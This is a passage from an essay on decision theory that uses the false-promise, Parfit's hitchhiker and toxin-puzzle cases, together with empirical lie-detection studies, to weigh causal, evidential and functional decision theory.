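The assumption that the driver is equally accurate about payers and non-payers only simplifies the calculation. A suspicious driver might catch nearly every non-payer but also abandon many honest people. Let a be the chance that she believes a payer, and b the chance that she believes a non-payer. With a fare of 10, payers do better if 90a is more than 100b, so she has to believe them more than about 1.11 times as often as non-payers. With a fare of 50, she has to believe them more than twice as often.

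This is why an overall success rate can mislead. If eight in ten hitchhikers would pay, a driver who picks up everybody judges 80 per cent of them correctly, but those who wouldn't pay lose nothing by it, because they get a ride too.

### Words, plans and character

What CDT recommends depends on what the hearer is responding to, and in particular on whether the speaker can still influence it.

The farmer's trusting neighbour helps because of what she says. Her later choice to pay or refuse has no effect on his help, so CDT recommends the false promise.

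A hearer might respond instead to the speaker's present plan, which shows in her face and causes him to help or to stay at home. If she can still influence her plan, CDT can evaluate it by its effects, and planning to pay has excellent effects. So CDT recommends planning to pay, if she can form that plan while expecting to abandon it tomorrow, which is doubtful. Binding herself is more reliable. If the hitchhiker gave the driver a watch that the hitchhiker valued at 20, to be returned on payment, then paying would be his best option once in town. He could then sincerely say "I will pay".

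Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, have a formal model of people whose changes of plan may show. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, which is more than c. Someone who intends to cooperate thinks there is a chance β that the other player will too. He also thinks that if he switches to defecting, there is a chance α that the other player will notice and defect in response. The two acts are then worth:

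Cooperate: βb − c

Defect: (1 − α)βb

Cooperating is better if αβb is more than c. If b is 100, c is 10 and β is 0.8, he should cooperate if he thinks the chance that the other player would notice, α, is above 12.5 per cent. This calculation holds under CDT because switching plans would cause the other player to defect.

Capraro and Halpern use the model to explain why people cooperate even in anonymous experiments, where nobody can detect what they plan to do. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others can detect their plans. The model depends only on the player's beliefs, which may be wrong. The paper cites work by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. People who think their own lies are easy to detect have a reason not to make false promises, even to hearers who would have believed them.

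The model doesn't give the hitchhiker a reason to pay once he is in town. Its players choose at the same time, so one player's change of plan can leak before the other has acted. But when the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, the driver has already rescued him. Changing his plan then can't affect the rescue, so α is zero in that respect, and CDT recommends not paying.

Finally, the hearer might respond to a character that the speaker acquired long before they met. His character causes both what he does in town and the impression he makes on the driver, which leads her to take him or leave him. What he does in town has no effect on that impression, and neither do his words if she ignores them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Newcomb's problem for a CDT agent in the same way, as a case in which a predisposition causes both the choice and the prediction, the prediction determines what is in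 the box, and the choice affects neither the prediction nor the box. CDT recommends refusing to pay for the same reason that it recommends taking both boxes. If the question had come up years earlier, before his character had set, CDT would have recommended becoming a person who pays.

Only this last case of the three has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Parfit's own example belongs here too, although the driver reads the man's present state of mind. The man can't choose that state of mind, because it consists of knowing what he will do, and the fact that he is never self-denying settles what he will do.

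The closest match to the hitchhiker's case is Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent and the agent sees the million before choosing. The hitchhiker in town can likewise see that he has been rescued. EDT therefore recommends not paying, even though it recommends taking only one box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. Functional decision theory recommends paying, because it treats the driver's forecast as depending on the same decision procedure that the hitchhiker uses in town. When he considers refusing, he has to suppose that she probably left him in the desert. Whether CDT's loss here discredits it is a separate question.

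### Do people leak their decisions?

Nate Soares argues that this matters outside philosophy, even though perfect mind-readers don't exist. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, a post on the blog Minding Our Way, he says that people constantly reveal how they are going to decide, through facial expressions, posture and habit, and that others constantly act on this imperfect information. He mentions two unreliable people he knows who blame bad luck for their failure to keep a job. Neither can behave unreliably while seeming reliable, and he thinks both would gain by becoming trustworthy.

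His example is a job interview. A candidate comes across as confident or shy, and then acts boldly or timidly. A candidate who seems confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whatever they do next. A candidate who seems shy gets nothing if they act timidly, and gets laughed at if they act boldly, which is as bad as losing $10. Candidates seem confident if they know they will act boldly and shy if they know they will act timidly.

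Let s be the candidate's probability that they came across as shy. By the time they have to act, their manner has already made its impression, so acting boldly gains nothing and has an expected cost of 10s dollars. CDT therefore recommends acting timidly. A candidate who knows they will act timidly comes across as shy, and so misses out on $100,000 to avoid a $10 embarrassment.

Soares accepts that a CDT agent who foresaw the interview would commit itself to being bold. He adds that it would then have to use something other than causal reasoning in the interview itself. Whether it would have to depends on how it commits itself. If it had bet a friend $20 that it would be bold, it would choose to be bold in the interview by ordinary causal reasoning, because losing the $20 would be worse than being laughed at.

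A reader of the post objected that a correlation between the leaked information and the act isn't enough. Different information would also have to leak if the person were going to act differently. Soares agreed and added this condition to the post.

The condition is quite hard to meet. The same reader proposed a model in which a person's values cause both what he says and what he does. Someone who doesn't value being trustworthy might often talk about not wanting to be a sucker, and people who hear this trust him less. If he kept one particular promise for tactical reasons, he would still have talked the same way beforehand and made the same impression. The interview might work the same way. Perhaps confident candidates are those who don't mind being laughed at, and a shy candidate who resolved to be bold would still look shy.

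On this model, paying the driver is like abstaining in the smoking lesion problem, a standard example in the dispute between CDT and EDT. In that hypothetical case, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Abstaining does not remove the lesion. Likewise, paying the fare does not change the untrustworthy values that put the driver off.

CDT gives the same advice in either case, because the act doesn't influence the impression. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a CDT agent can use the same causal diagram, relabeled, for the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem. But the cases differ in what the agent loses by planning to refuse. If the driver is reading what the hitchhiker will do, he would have got a ride if he had been going to pay. If she is reading his values, he would have been stranded anyway, so his plan to refuse lost him nothing.

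Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish such cases by asking what a CDT agent would commit itself to in advance. Before the prediction is made, it would bind itself to take one box, because this would change the prediction. It wouldn't bind itself to give up smoking, because this wouldn't prevent the cancer. Suppose a farmer who doesn't care about keeping her word secretly signs a contract that will force her to pay her neighbour. If he now finds her more convincing, he was reading what she was going to do, and if she seems as shifty as before, he was reading her values.

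People probably reveal some of their future choices and not others. A speaker who is concealing a plan may well show some strain that a sincere speaker doesn't. But a hitchhiker who sincerely meant to pay, then heard a persuasive argument against it in town, could refuse without having shown any sign of it in the desert. Soares's condition holds only for decisions the speaker has in some sense already made.

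Slepian and Ames (2016) tested another possible link between looks and conduct. People largely agree about which faces look trustworthy, so someone with such a face has been trusted all his life. He may therefore come to expect trust and behave accordingly. The researchers asked people how often they expected their partners to trust them, then had them choose between lying and telling the truth in ten separate interactions. If looks shape conduct in this way, others can predict a person's behaviour from his face without the face revealing any decision, and he couldn't improve the impression he makes by resolving to be honest.

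### How well people detect lies

Soares is right that the information doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to be good enough for the stakes. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without special aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time overall, correctly classifying 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

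So if the driver is an average judge, a is 0.61 and b is 0.53. The table shows the consequences for hitchhikers who say they will pay.

| Cost of paying, when help is worth 100 | Expected value to payers | Expected value to non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.9 | 53 |
| 30 (the farmer's wages) | 42.7 | 53 |
| 50 | 30.5 | 53 |

Payers come out ahead only if the fare is below about 13. So with an ordinary judge of character, a liar in the farmer's position does better than an honest person. When a life is at stake and the fare is $1,000, even this weak ability to judge character makes it much better to be a payer. Arbital's remark that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces, if anything, overstates the skill required.

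These averages come from studies that aren't much like the desert case. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2012) point out in *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* that in the typical experiment the researchers tell people to lie, which may make them feel less guilty and make their lies harder to detect. The liars also usually earn nothing by succeeding.

The case would be different if the driver had Ekman's supposed powers, but it isn't clear that anyone does. Belot and colleagues cite research in which federal officers and secret service agents did better than untrained people. But Bond and DePaulo later looked at individual judges, and Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best score, about 75 per cent, was no higher than one would expect from lucky guessing. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

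### How well people predict cooperation

Game shows come closer to the hitchhiker's situation, with real money and people who choose for themselves whether to lie. Belot and colleagues used a Dutch show that ended in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Two players talked face to face, then each chose to share or grab a prize, typically around €1,700. If both shared, they split it. If only one grabbed, that player took everything, and if both grabbed, neither got anything. The researchers showed episodes to 169 people, mostly students, and paid them for accurate estimates of how likely each player was to share.

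The viewers' estimates were only 7 percentage points higher for players who shared than for players who grabbed. If a driver's chance of stopping equalled such an estimate, payers would do better only with fares up to about 13, about the same limit as with Bond and DePaulo's figures. When the researchers reduced each estimate to a yes or no, the viewers were right 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

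Players' promises were better evidence of what they would do than viewers realised. Of the players who volunteered a promise to share, 73 per cent shared, compared with 28 per cent of those who made no promise. Viewers who heard such a promise raised their estimates of the chance that the player would share by only about 5 percentage points, and they couldn't tell which of these promises were false.

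Sometimes the presenter asked players outright whether they would share. All but one said yes, but only 26 per cent of them kept their word. Viewers seemed able to spot the liars. Their average estimate rose from 43 to 53 per cent for truthful players and fell from 56 to 52 per cent for liars. Belot and colleagues call this the "Columbo effect", after the television detective who catches suspects off guard with one last question. It gives some support to Arbital's version of the driver, who asks a lot of questions.

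But the estimates for the two groups ended up almost equal. The questions corrected a mistaken first impression and left viewers little reason to trust one group more than the other. The finding also depends on very few people, since only about five players kept a promise the presenter had prompted.

Some earlier experiments reported that people can predict each other's choices better than chance, but Belot and colleagues object to how these studies defined chance. In one experiment, by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma and then predicted each other's choices with an accuracy 11 percentage points above chance. If 75 per cent of players cooperate, someone who predicts cooperation at random 75 per cent of the time will be right 62.5 per cent of the time, and the studies used this kind of figure as their benchmark. But someone who always predicts cooperation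 will be right 75 per cent of the time without any insight into the other players. The people in these studies did no better than they would have done by always predicting cooperation.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2023), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, studied the British show *Golden Balls*, which had similar rules and an average prize of more than £13,000. Contestants almost always said they would split the prize, but 46 per cent then tried to steal it. Participants watched 20 clips of these conversations and predicted what the contestants would do. If one contestant split and another stole, participants' predictions would rank the two correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Telling participants after each clip what the contestant had done didn't make them noticeably more accurate.

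A fairly simple algorithm scored 71 per cent on the same measure, using the contestants' faces, voices and words. In the cases where it was most confident, it was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 51 to 53 per cent for people. So the conversations contained usable information, and people missed most of it. The algorithm also used the size of the prize and whether the contestant had made an explicit promise. Neither is an involuntary sign of a decision, so not all of the information was leakage in Soares's sense.

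*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* reports a similar gap. Unaided judges were right 46 per cent of the time, not significantly different from chance, and an algorithm was right 67 per cent of the time. That is almost exactly the threshold for a fare of 50, but the algorithm was much better with lies than with truths. Half of the statements were true, and its published error rates imply that it accepted about 53 per cent of the truths and only 19 per cent of the lies. If the driver relied on it and charged 50, payers would expect about 26 and non-payers about 19. The two would do equally well at a fare of about 64. If the farmer's neighbour used the same algorithm, farmers who pay would do better than those who don't, at least until farmers learned to fool it.

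## Can an agent sincerely promise what it expects not to do?

If the farmer's neighbour can read her plan and helps only when he sees that she plans to pay him, she has a reason to plan to pay, because doing so leaves her 70 better off even after she has paid. But she knows that once he has done the work, she will do better by refusing to pay. Can she still plan to pay?

### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) isolates the difficulty in a case with no promise and nobody to cheat. A billionaire offers a man $1 million if, at midnight tonight, the man intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner, which he has every reason to trust, will check his intention at midnight. If he passes, he will be paid tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking, and he can then change his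 mind and keep the money.

He first considers intending tonight to drink the toxin and changing his mind in the morning, but someone who plans to change his mind doesn't intend to drink. Next he looks for ways to give himself a reason to drink. He could promise someone who would never release him that he will drink it, sign a contract that gives everything he owns to his least favourite political party if he doesn't, or hire a hitman to enforce the plan. The billionaire's contract forbids all of these, as well as hypnosis and arranging to forget the terms. As midnight approaches, he grits his teeth and mutters that he will drink the toxin.

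The argument that he can't win goes like this:

1. Tomorrow afternoon the money will be in his account or it won't, whatever he does with the vial.
2. So he will have no reason to drink, and a good reason not to.
3. He knows this at midnight and expects to act sensibly, so he is sure that he won't drink.
4. Nobody can intend to do what they are sure they won't do.

He would happily drink the toxin if he had to drink it to get the million, so fear of it isn't the obstacle. The puzzle arises for EDT as well as CDT. By the afternoon he can check his bank balance, so EDT also recommends leaving the vial alone, just as it recommends that the rescued hitchhiker keep his money.

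Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. If they were commands that people give themselves, the man would only have to watch the clock and issue one at midnight. Kavka compares intentions to beliefs, which people can't adopt just because they want to.

### From drinking to paying

The farmer can say "I will pay", but to mean it she has to plan to pay. If she cares only about the work and the money, she will have no reason to pay tomorrow, and she will be 30 better off if she doesn't. She knows this today, so she is sure that she will refuse and can't plan to pay. If she said "I will pay" anyway, she would be making a false promise, and this neighbour would see that.

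Kavka's list of forbidden tricks suggests how other farmers could promise sincerely. A promise to a third party would help the man in Kavka's puzzle only if he minded breaking it. Likewise, a farmer who minds breaking her word more than parting with the wages has a reason to pay once she has promised. She therefore expects to pay, so she can plan to do so and mean her promise.

### Reasons and expectations

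The argument links having no reason to do something with expecting not to do it, but a person can have no reason to do something and still expect to do it. Mele (1992) gives the example of Ted in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, and Rudy-Hiller (2019) examines it at length in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* A curse makes Ted drink any vial of toxin he comes across, and he can choose only whether to drink it intentionally. His intentions also last until he finds a sufficient reason to drop them. If the billionaire makes Ted the offer, Ted can intend to drink and collect the million. He will have no good reason to drink, but he will drink anyway, so he has no reason to abandon the intention. Mele concludes that other people can't form the intention because they are convinced they won't even try to drink.

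Rudy-Hiller thinks this conviction has a deeper source, which is that people can't intend to do something if they believe they will have no motive that could explain their doing it. The motive needn't justify the act, since people form weak-willed intentions to do things they think are mistakes. Ted's motive for drinking is just that he formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it.

On either account, a farmer could plan to pay without having a good reason to. She might know that she settles her bills out of habit, or that she is foolishly generous whenever she has cash. She would then expect to pay, so she could promise to sincerely. But she can't plan to pay while being confident that tomorrow she will do whatever then has the best effects. A CDT agent has that confidence if it knows that it follows CDT and knows what it wants.

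The advantages of having a plan can still influence which plan an agent forms. Rudy-Hiller mentions people who settle a question now so they can stop thinking about it and do something else. Similarly, a farmer willing to pay in either coin or corn might plan to pay in corn because her neighbour will like seeing that plan. She is choosing between two acts she is willing to perform, whereas the original farmer isn't willing to pay at all.

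### Gauthier: the best course she can choose

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, agrees that nobody can sincerely promise to do what they know they will have sufficient reason not to do. His example adapts Hume's story of the two neighbours. The farmer whose crops ripen first will retire to Florida after the harvest, so his reputation doesn't matter. He is a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. Gauthier denies that this farmer will have sufficient reason not to keep his word. Gauthier speaks of "assurances" to keep the moral associations of promising out of the argument.

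The farmer would do best by sincerely assuring his neighbour of help and then not giving it. He could do each, but he can't plan to do both, because a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it. Of the plans he can adopt, the best is to give the assurance and honour it. Gauthier takes this as a reason to honour it that outweighs the gain from breaking it.

One might reply that this reason is the stronger one when the farmer speaks but not when he has to act. Gauthier answers that if the farmer foresees this change, he can't be sincere when he speaks. A more stubborn critic, who Gauthier suggests might be Parfit, says that the farmer would benefit from *believing* that honouring the assurance is rational, although it isn't. Gauthier answers that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the acts it makes possible. The farmer gets help with his harvest if he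 deliberates as Gauthier recommends, but would harvest alone if he always chose the best act available at the time.

His test is whether honouring an assurance leaves the agent better off than giving none. In the original example, the farmer would have had 20 if she had said nothing. Paying leaves her with 70, so she should pay. If she had promised 90, paying would leave her with only 10, so she should refuse. She can foresee this, so she couldn't have promised 90 sincerely. The most she can sincerely promise is 80.

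An agent who discovers that she offered more than she needed to is still bound by her offer. Gauthier gives the example of someone who offers $100 for an object the owner would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to the buyer, the deal still leaves the buyer no worse off than making no offer. If buyers went back on every offer they came to think excessive, sellers wouldn't deal with them.

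By the same test, it is rational to drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier argues that it would be worth spending a night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into one's mouth, if this convinced the billionaire. Deciding to drink would earn the same million without the night on the couch, so he thinks it must be rational too. But a resolution, unlike the straps, leaves the later choice open. Rudy-Hiller reports that in a later paper on the toxin, Gauthier again assumed that intending to drink and then not drinking isn't a feasible course of action. That is plausible at midnight, when the man would have to choose both together. By the afternoon he has already earned the money by intending to drink, and he only has to decide whether to drink.

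Uncertainty creates a problem even for people who accept the test. In Gauthier's example, exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the farmer and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to offer it. But if he is unlucky, honouring the assurance leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had by harvesting alone, and by the test he should break it. His neighbour gets 10 if the farmer returns the help, 0 if he doesn't, and 9 if the neighbour never helps. An assurance that the farmer will honour only if he is lucky is therefore worth 8 on average to the neighbour, who does better by not helping.

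Gauthier responds by applying the test to policies. Someone with a policy of giving and honouring such assurances may be better off than someone without one, even after an unlucky harvest. This response works for people who make many promises, but not for a farmer who makes only one.

His account conflicts with CDT. On payday, CDT compares only paying with refusing. The 20 she would have expected from silence plays no part in the choice, because she has already received the help. She may wish she were someone who followed Gauthier's rule, but under CDT that wish is no reason to pay.

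### Bratman: plans and regret

Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, also thinks a plan can affect what it is rational to do, but in fewer cases. People use plans to organise their lives and coordinate with others, and plans would be useless for this if people dropped them too readily. So there is a presumption in favour of keeping to a plan. A clear preference for something else normally defeats this presumption, and keeping to the plan anyway would be what he calls "policy worship".

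Temptation can be an exception. In Bratman's example, someone who wants to work after dinner has a policy of drinking one glass of wine. Halfway through the meal, they would prefer a second glass, just this once. If they know they would later regret drinking it, and would be glad if they had refused, that knowledge can undermine the authority of the preference.

In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) sets out the two principles behind this view. According to the linking principle, an agent shouldn't form an intention that it believes it should rationally abandon when the time comes. The no-regret condition requires that, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad if it had stuck to the plan and would regret it if it hadn't.

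The toxin plan fails both parts. If the man drank the toxin, he would think the next day that he had been ill for nothing, and if he didn't drink it, he would have nothing to regret. He should therefore expect to abandon the plan, so the linking principle rules out forming it. The same is true of the farmer. She would be glad she made the plan, since it got her the help, but not that she stuck to it on payday, since that only lost her 30. So Bratman's view, like Kavka's, implies that she can't rationally mean "I will pay".

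Suppose instead that the farmer values keeping her word but knows that she will want to keep the money once she has it, and that she will be ashamed of this a week later. On Bratman's view, she can rationally plan to pay and then pay despite the temptation. CDT also recommends paying if, on payday, she cares enough about the coming shame. If she doesn't care about it then, CDT recommends refusing, because it uses her values at the time of choice. So the two views can disagree about a farmer whose values waver, but they agree about the original farmer, who wants the same things throughout.

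Holton's example of Yuri raises a difficulty for the regret test. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and vows undying commitment to whichever he is with, so neither can trust him. It would clearly be rational for him to stick with one of them. But if he is contented by temperament, he won't regret leaving either, and if he is discontented, he will regret staying with either. A farmer who never regrets anything would also fail the test, even if she sincerely valued keeping her word. The test seems to depend too much on temperament to settle whether a promise can be sincere.

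### Choosing intentions instead of acts

Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that decision theory is about which decisions are rational, and that to decide is to form an intention. If so, perhaps CDT shouldn't rank acts such as speaking and paying.

The counterexample comes from the philosopher Andy Egan, who described cases like this one. A man has a button that would kill all psychopaths, and he would like to kill them as long as he survives. He doubts that he is a psychopath, so CDT recommends pressing the button. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would press it, so deciding to press would convince him that he was about to die.

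If the man's options are intentions, a defender of CDT can say that he would reconsider as soon as he decided to press. If he foresees this, he has no reason to form an intention he will immediately drop.

To apply the proposal to the farmer, we can assume that her neighbour reads her plan correctly 90 per cent of the time and helps if he thinks she plans to pay.

| What she plans | What she later does | Expected value to her |
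|---|---|---|
| To refuse | Refuses | 10 |
| To pay | Pays | 63 |
| To pay | Changes her mind and refuses | 90 |

CDT now recommends planning to pay, whether or not she ends up paying, because the plan itself causes her neighbour to help. This result doesn't depend on Gauthier's test or Bratman's.

Expecting to reconsider makes the intention pointless for the man with the button. However, it raises the value of the farmer's intention from 63 to 90, because her intention has already had its effect by the time she reconsiders. But if she is sure that she will drop it, she can't form it in the first place. Treating options as intentions therefore shows how CDT should value the plan, but leaves open whether the farmer has that option.

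The toxin puzzle also weakens one argument for treating options as decisions. Some philosophers prefer this view because people can be wrong about which acts they are able to perform but supposedly always know which decisions they can make. However, the man muttering at midnight may well not know whether he can decide to drink.

The proposal works better for agents who don't always reconsider their plans. Bratman observes that people have limited cognitive resources and often carry out their plans without reconsidering them. Suppose the farmer is like this, and her neighbour does the work as she expected. Nothing prompts her to think again, so she pays. If she knows this about herself, she can sincerely plan to pay, and CDT recommends that she make that plan. CDT never has to recommend the payment itself, because she doesn't ask on payday whether to pay. But a farmer who works out the best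 act afresh each day can't rely on such a habit.

### Promising against the evidence

People often make promises they have reason to think they will break. *The Promising Puzzle* gives the examples of promising to stay faithful, be on time and quit smoking. In *Promising against the Evidence*, Marušić (2013) asks whether such promises are irresponsible. A speaker who doesn't believe he will follow through seems insincere, and one who does believe it seems irrational.

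Marušić argues that someone who promises to do something despite evidence that he won't may be neither insincere nor irrational. When it is up to us whether we do something, our reasons for doing it partly determine whether it is rational to believe that we will. So a smoker with good reasons to quit can sometimes rationally believe that he will, even if an observer who looked at his record would expect him to fail.

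*Promising to Try* (2015) replies that responsible people in this position typically promise only to try. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, objects that when the act is entirely up to the speaker, such a promise disguises a choice as something that circumstances might prevent. The objection is convincing in the farmer's case, because "I'll try to pay you" is an evasion if she has the wages in her purse. It is less convincing for a smoker, who may have less control over his cravings than the farmer has over paying.

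Suppose the smoker and a farmer each think they have a 30 per cent chance of keeping their word. The smoker has decided to quit but doubts he will manage it. His reasons for quitting will still hold next month, and he fully expects to try, so he meets Mele's condition for having the intention. The farmer has no doubt that she will be able to pay, but she has not decided to. She is unsure only because she might have a fit of generosity. If she plans to refuse, her promise is false, even though she is as likely as the smoker to keep her word.

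Marušić's argument doesn't help the farmer, because it relies on the speaker's reasons for keeping the promise. Once she has had the help, all her reasons favour refusing to pay. If those reasons affect what she may rationally believe about tomorrow, they support the belief that she won't pay.

A sincere speaker can be a worse risk than an insincere one. Suppose another farmer always means to pay but usually spends the money on drink first. A neighbour who knew only that she planned to pay would come to help and probably go unpaid, but one who knew her record would stay at home.

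## Does the false promise show that causal decision theory is mistaken?

A farmer who follows CDT and cares only about work and money will lie to a neighbour who believes her, and will go without help from a neighbour who can see that she won't pay. Critics hold the lost help against the theory. Their argument goes like this:

1. If hearers can predict well enough what speakers will do, speakers who will keep their word do better than speakers who won't.
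2. An agent that follows CDT will break its word once it has what it wanted, unless something it cares about still depends on keeping it. It can foresee this.
3. So followers of CDT can expect to do worse in such cases than followers of some rival theory.
4. A correct theory of rational choice would not leave its followers foreseeably worse off than followers of a rival.
5. So CDT is not the correct theory.

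The argument works only if the hearer predicts what the speaker will do. If the neighbour goes by the farmer's words alone, functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same advice as CDT, which is to promise and then refuse, because what she decides tomorrow makes no difference to whether he helps. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same advice when an agent's act correlates only with its effects.

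So the false promise that works, the kind most people would object to, is no reason to prefer FDT. If the hearer can predict what the farmer will do, the lie gains her little or nothing. She loses his help because she is going to refuse to pay, so the argument is about the refusal rather than the lie.

### Judging a theory by its results

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares decision theorists to pharmacists testing a drug. An experimenter varies one thing and observes its effect on another. A decision theorist can vary either the act or the theory that the agent uses to choose its acts. Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is best understood as a disagreement about which of these to vary.

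Both experiments are easy to imagine with farmers. Suppose again that neighbours correctly predict whether a farmer will pay nine times in ten, and help those they expect to pay.

- To test the acts, take farmers whose neighbours have already done the work, and have half of them pay. Those who refuse end up 30 better off.
- To test the theories, give each farmer a theory before her neighbour looks at her, then see what happens. Farmers whose theory recommends paying average 63, and farmers whose theory recommends refusing average 10.

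Greene prefers to test decision theories by how well they help people get what they want. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all get in the way, but he finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle. He also draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a game in which two people in separate rooms each name "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either word, and choosing at random would win half the time. Most people say "heads" and do better than that. Schelling thought the best rule for such a game was a rational rule, however one justified it.

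Greene rejects the reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. The predictor rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Likewise, the neighbour helps a farmer if he expects her to pay, whether from principle, habit or miscalculation. Greene excludes cases where the reward depends on the theory itself, such as a demon who kills followers of CDT, just as poisoning the patients who take a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is useless.

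Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar line. They imagine a predictor who enriches only people who always choose the act that comes first in the alphabet, and say that this would prove nothing in favour of the alphabetical rule. But they call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that dilemma, and they know of no fair problem in which FDT does systematically worse than a rival. They add that anyone would be glad if a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wanted. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from their children.

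### Rules for keeping one's word

Critics who accept the argument need a better theory. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier retreated from the bolder view of his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The book defends the constrained maximiser, an agent disposed to carry out the plan that it was best to adopt, even if a different act has since become better. In Greene's restatement, if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, and the plan includes a later act, the agent should do that act when the time comes.

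The farmer's plan to pay passes this test if she evaluates it before her neighbour looks at her, because it is then worth 63 and a plan to refuse is worth 10. It fails if she evaluates it after he has done the work, because refusing is then worth 100 and paying is worth 70. Greene complains that the theory doesn't specify when to evaluate the plan, although only an early time makes its advice differ from CDT's.

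By Gauthier's later test, an agent should keep her word only if doing so leaves her better off than never having given it. Greene notes that this works for assurances but not for threats. Suppose the farmer would gain 50 if a neighbour moved a fence, and she could get him to move it by threatening to dam a stream they share. Damming it would leave her 20 worse off. If he gives in nine times in ten to someone who would carry out the threat, being such a person is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 20, or 43. But if he doesn't give in, damming the stream leaves her 20 worse off than if she had never threatened him, so by the later test she shouldn't do it. A neighbour who foresees this will ignore her threat. Many people would count this result in the test's favour, but someone who judges theories purely by success can't, because the farmer does worse by following the test.

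Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) makes the evaluation depend on a resolution that the agent actually made. McClennen's resolute chooser works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve, so a farmer who resolved yesterday to pay will pay today. But suppose her neighbour formed his opinion of her at last year's harvest supper, before it occurred to her that she might need his help. She had no occasion to resolve anything, so she should do the same under resolute choice as under CDT, and if her neighbour foresaw that, he won't help her.

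Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) doesn't require the agent to have actually made a resolution. On this theory, the agent should do what it would have bound itself to do given the beliefs it would have had before it had any evidence. Greene doubts that this is enough if one evaluates the binding by its causal effects. Without evidence, an agent wouldn't know whether the prediction in Newcomb's problem had already been made. If it thought the chance that it could still influence the prediction was less than about one in a thousand, binding itself to take one box would look like a mistake.

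FDT doesn't depend on what the agent would have wanted at an earlier time. Suppose the farmer follows FDT, and it is the morning after the harvest. She asks what would be the case if her decision procedure's output in this situation were "pay", and what would be the case if it were "refuse". Her neighbour's forecast was an attempt to work out that same output, so she lets the forecast vary with it:

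Pay: 0.9 × (100 − 30) + 0.1 × 0 = 63

Refuse: 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10

So she pays. CDT treats the help as settled and compares 70 with 100.

These sums give some weight to her neighbour staying at home, which is odd, since she knows that he came. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an FDT agent that can see the million still values taking one box at about $990,000 and taking both at about $11,000. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If both work properly, it makes no sense to imagine one displaying a different answer while the other still displays 7336.

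But a fixed decision procedure can't give a different output for the same input, any more than a properly working calculator can. An FDT agent therefore has to work out what would be true if something mathematically impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of how to do this, although they think people manage it fairly well in practice.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed a version of their paper for a journal, later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If the farmer's procedure in fact outputs "pay", then supposing that it outputs "refuse" would let her conclude both that her neighbour stays at home and that he helps. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who refuses, which is at least possible.

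### Good dispositions and bad acts

Defenders of CDT can reply that paying, like taking one box, is irrational even though the disposition to do it may be worth having. Parfit argued along these lines with the example of a man whose family is threatened by an armed robber. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

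Schwarz describes a blackmailer who demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin the victim. The victim will never face a similar threat again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Functional decision theory (FDT) still recommends refusing, because the blackmailer is excellent at predicting who will pay and rarely threatens people who won't. Schwarz calls this insane, since the victim has already been threatened.

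Yudkowsky and Soares accept this kind of result too. In their own example, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, even though it has received the blackmail letter and knows that the blackmailer misjudged it. It refuses as long as blackmailers make this mistake less than once in a thousand times. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

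He has a better argument about what it means for one theory to do better than another. If we compare agents in the same situation, CDT does better. Among farmers whose neighbours have helped, those who refuse to pay are 30 richer, and farmers whose neighbours stayed at home have nothing to pay. Farmers who follow FDT do better overall only because they are in better situations.

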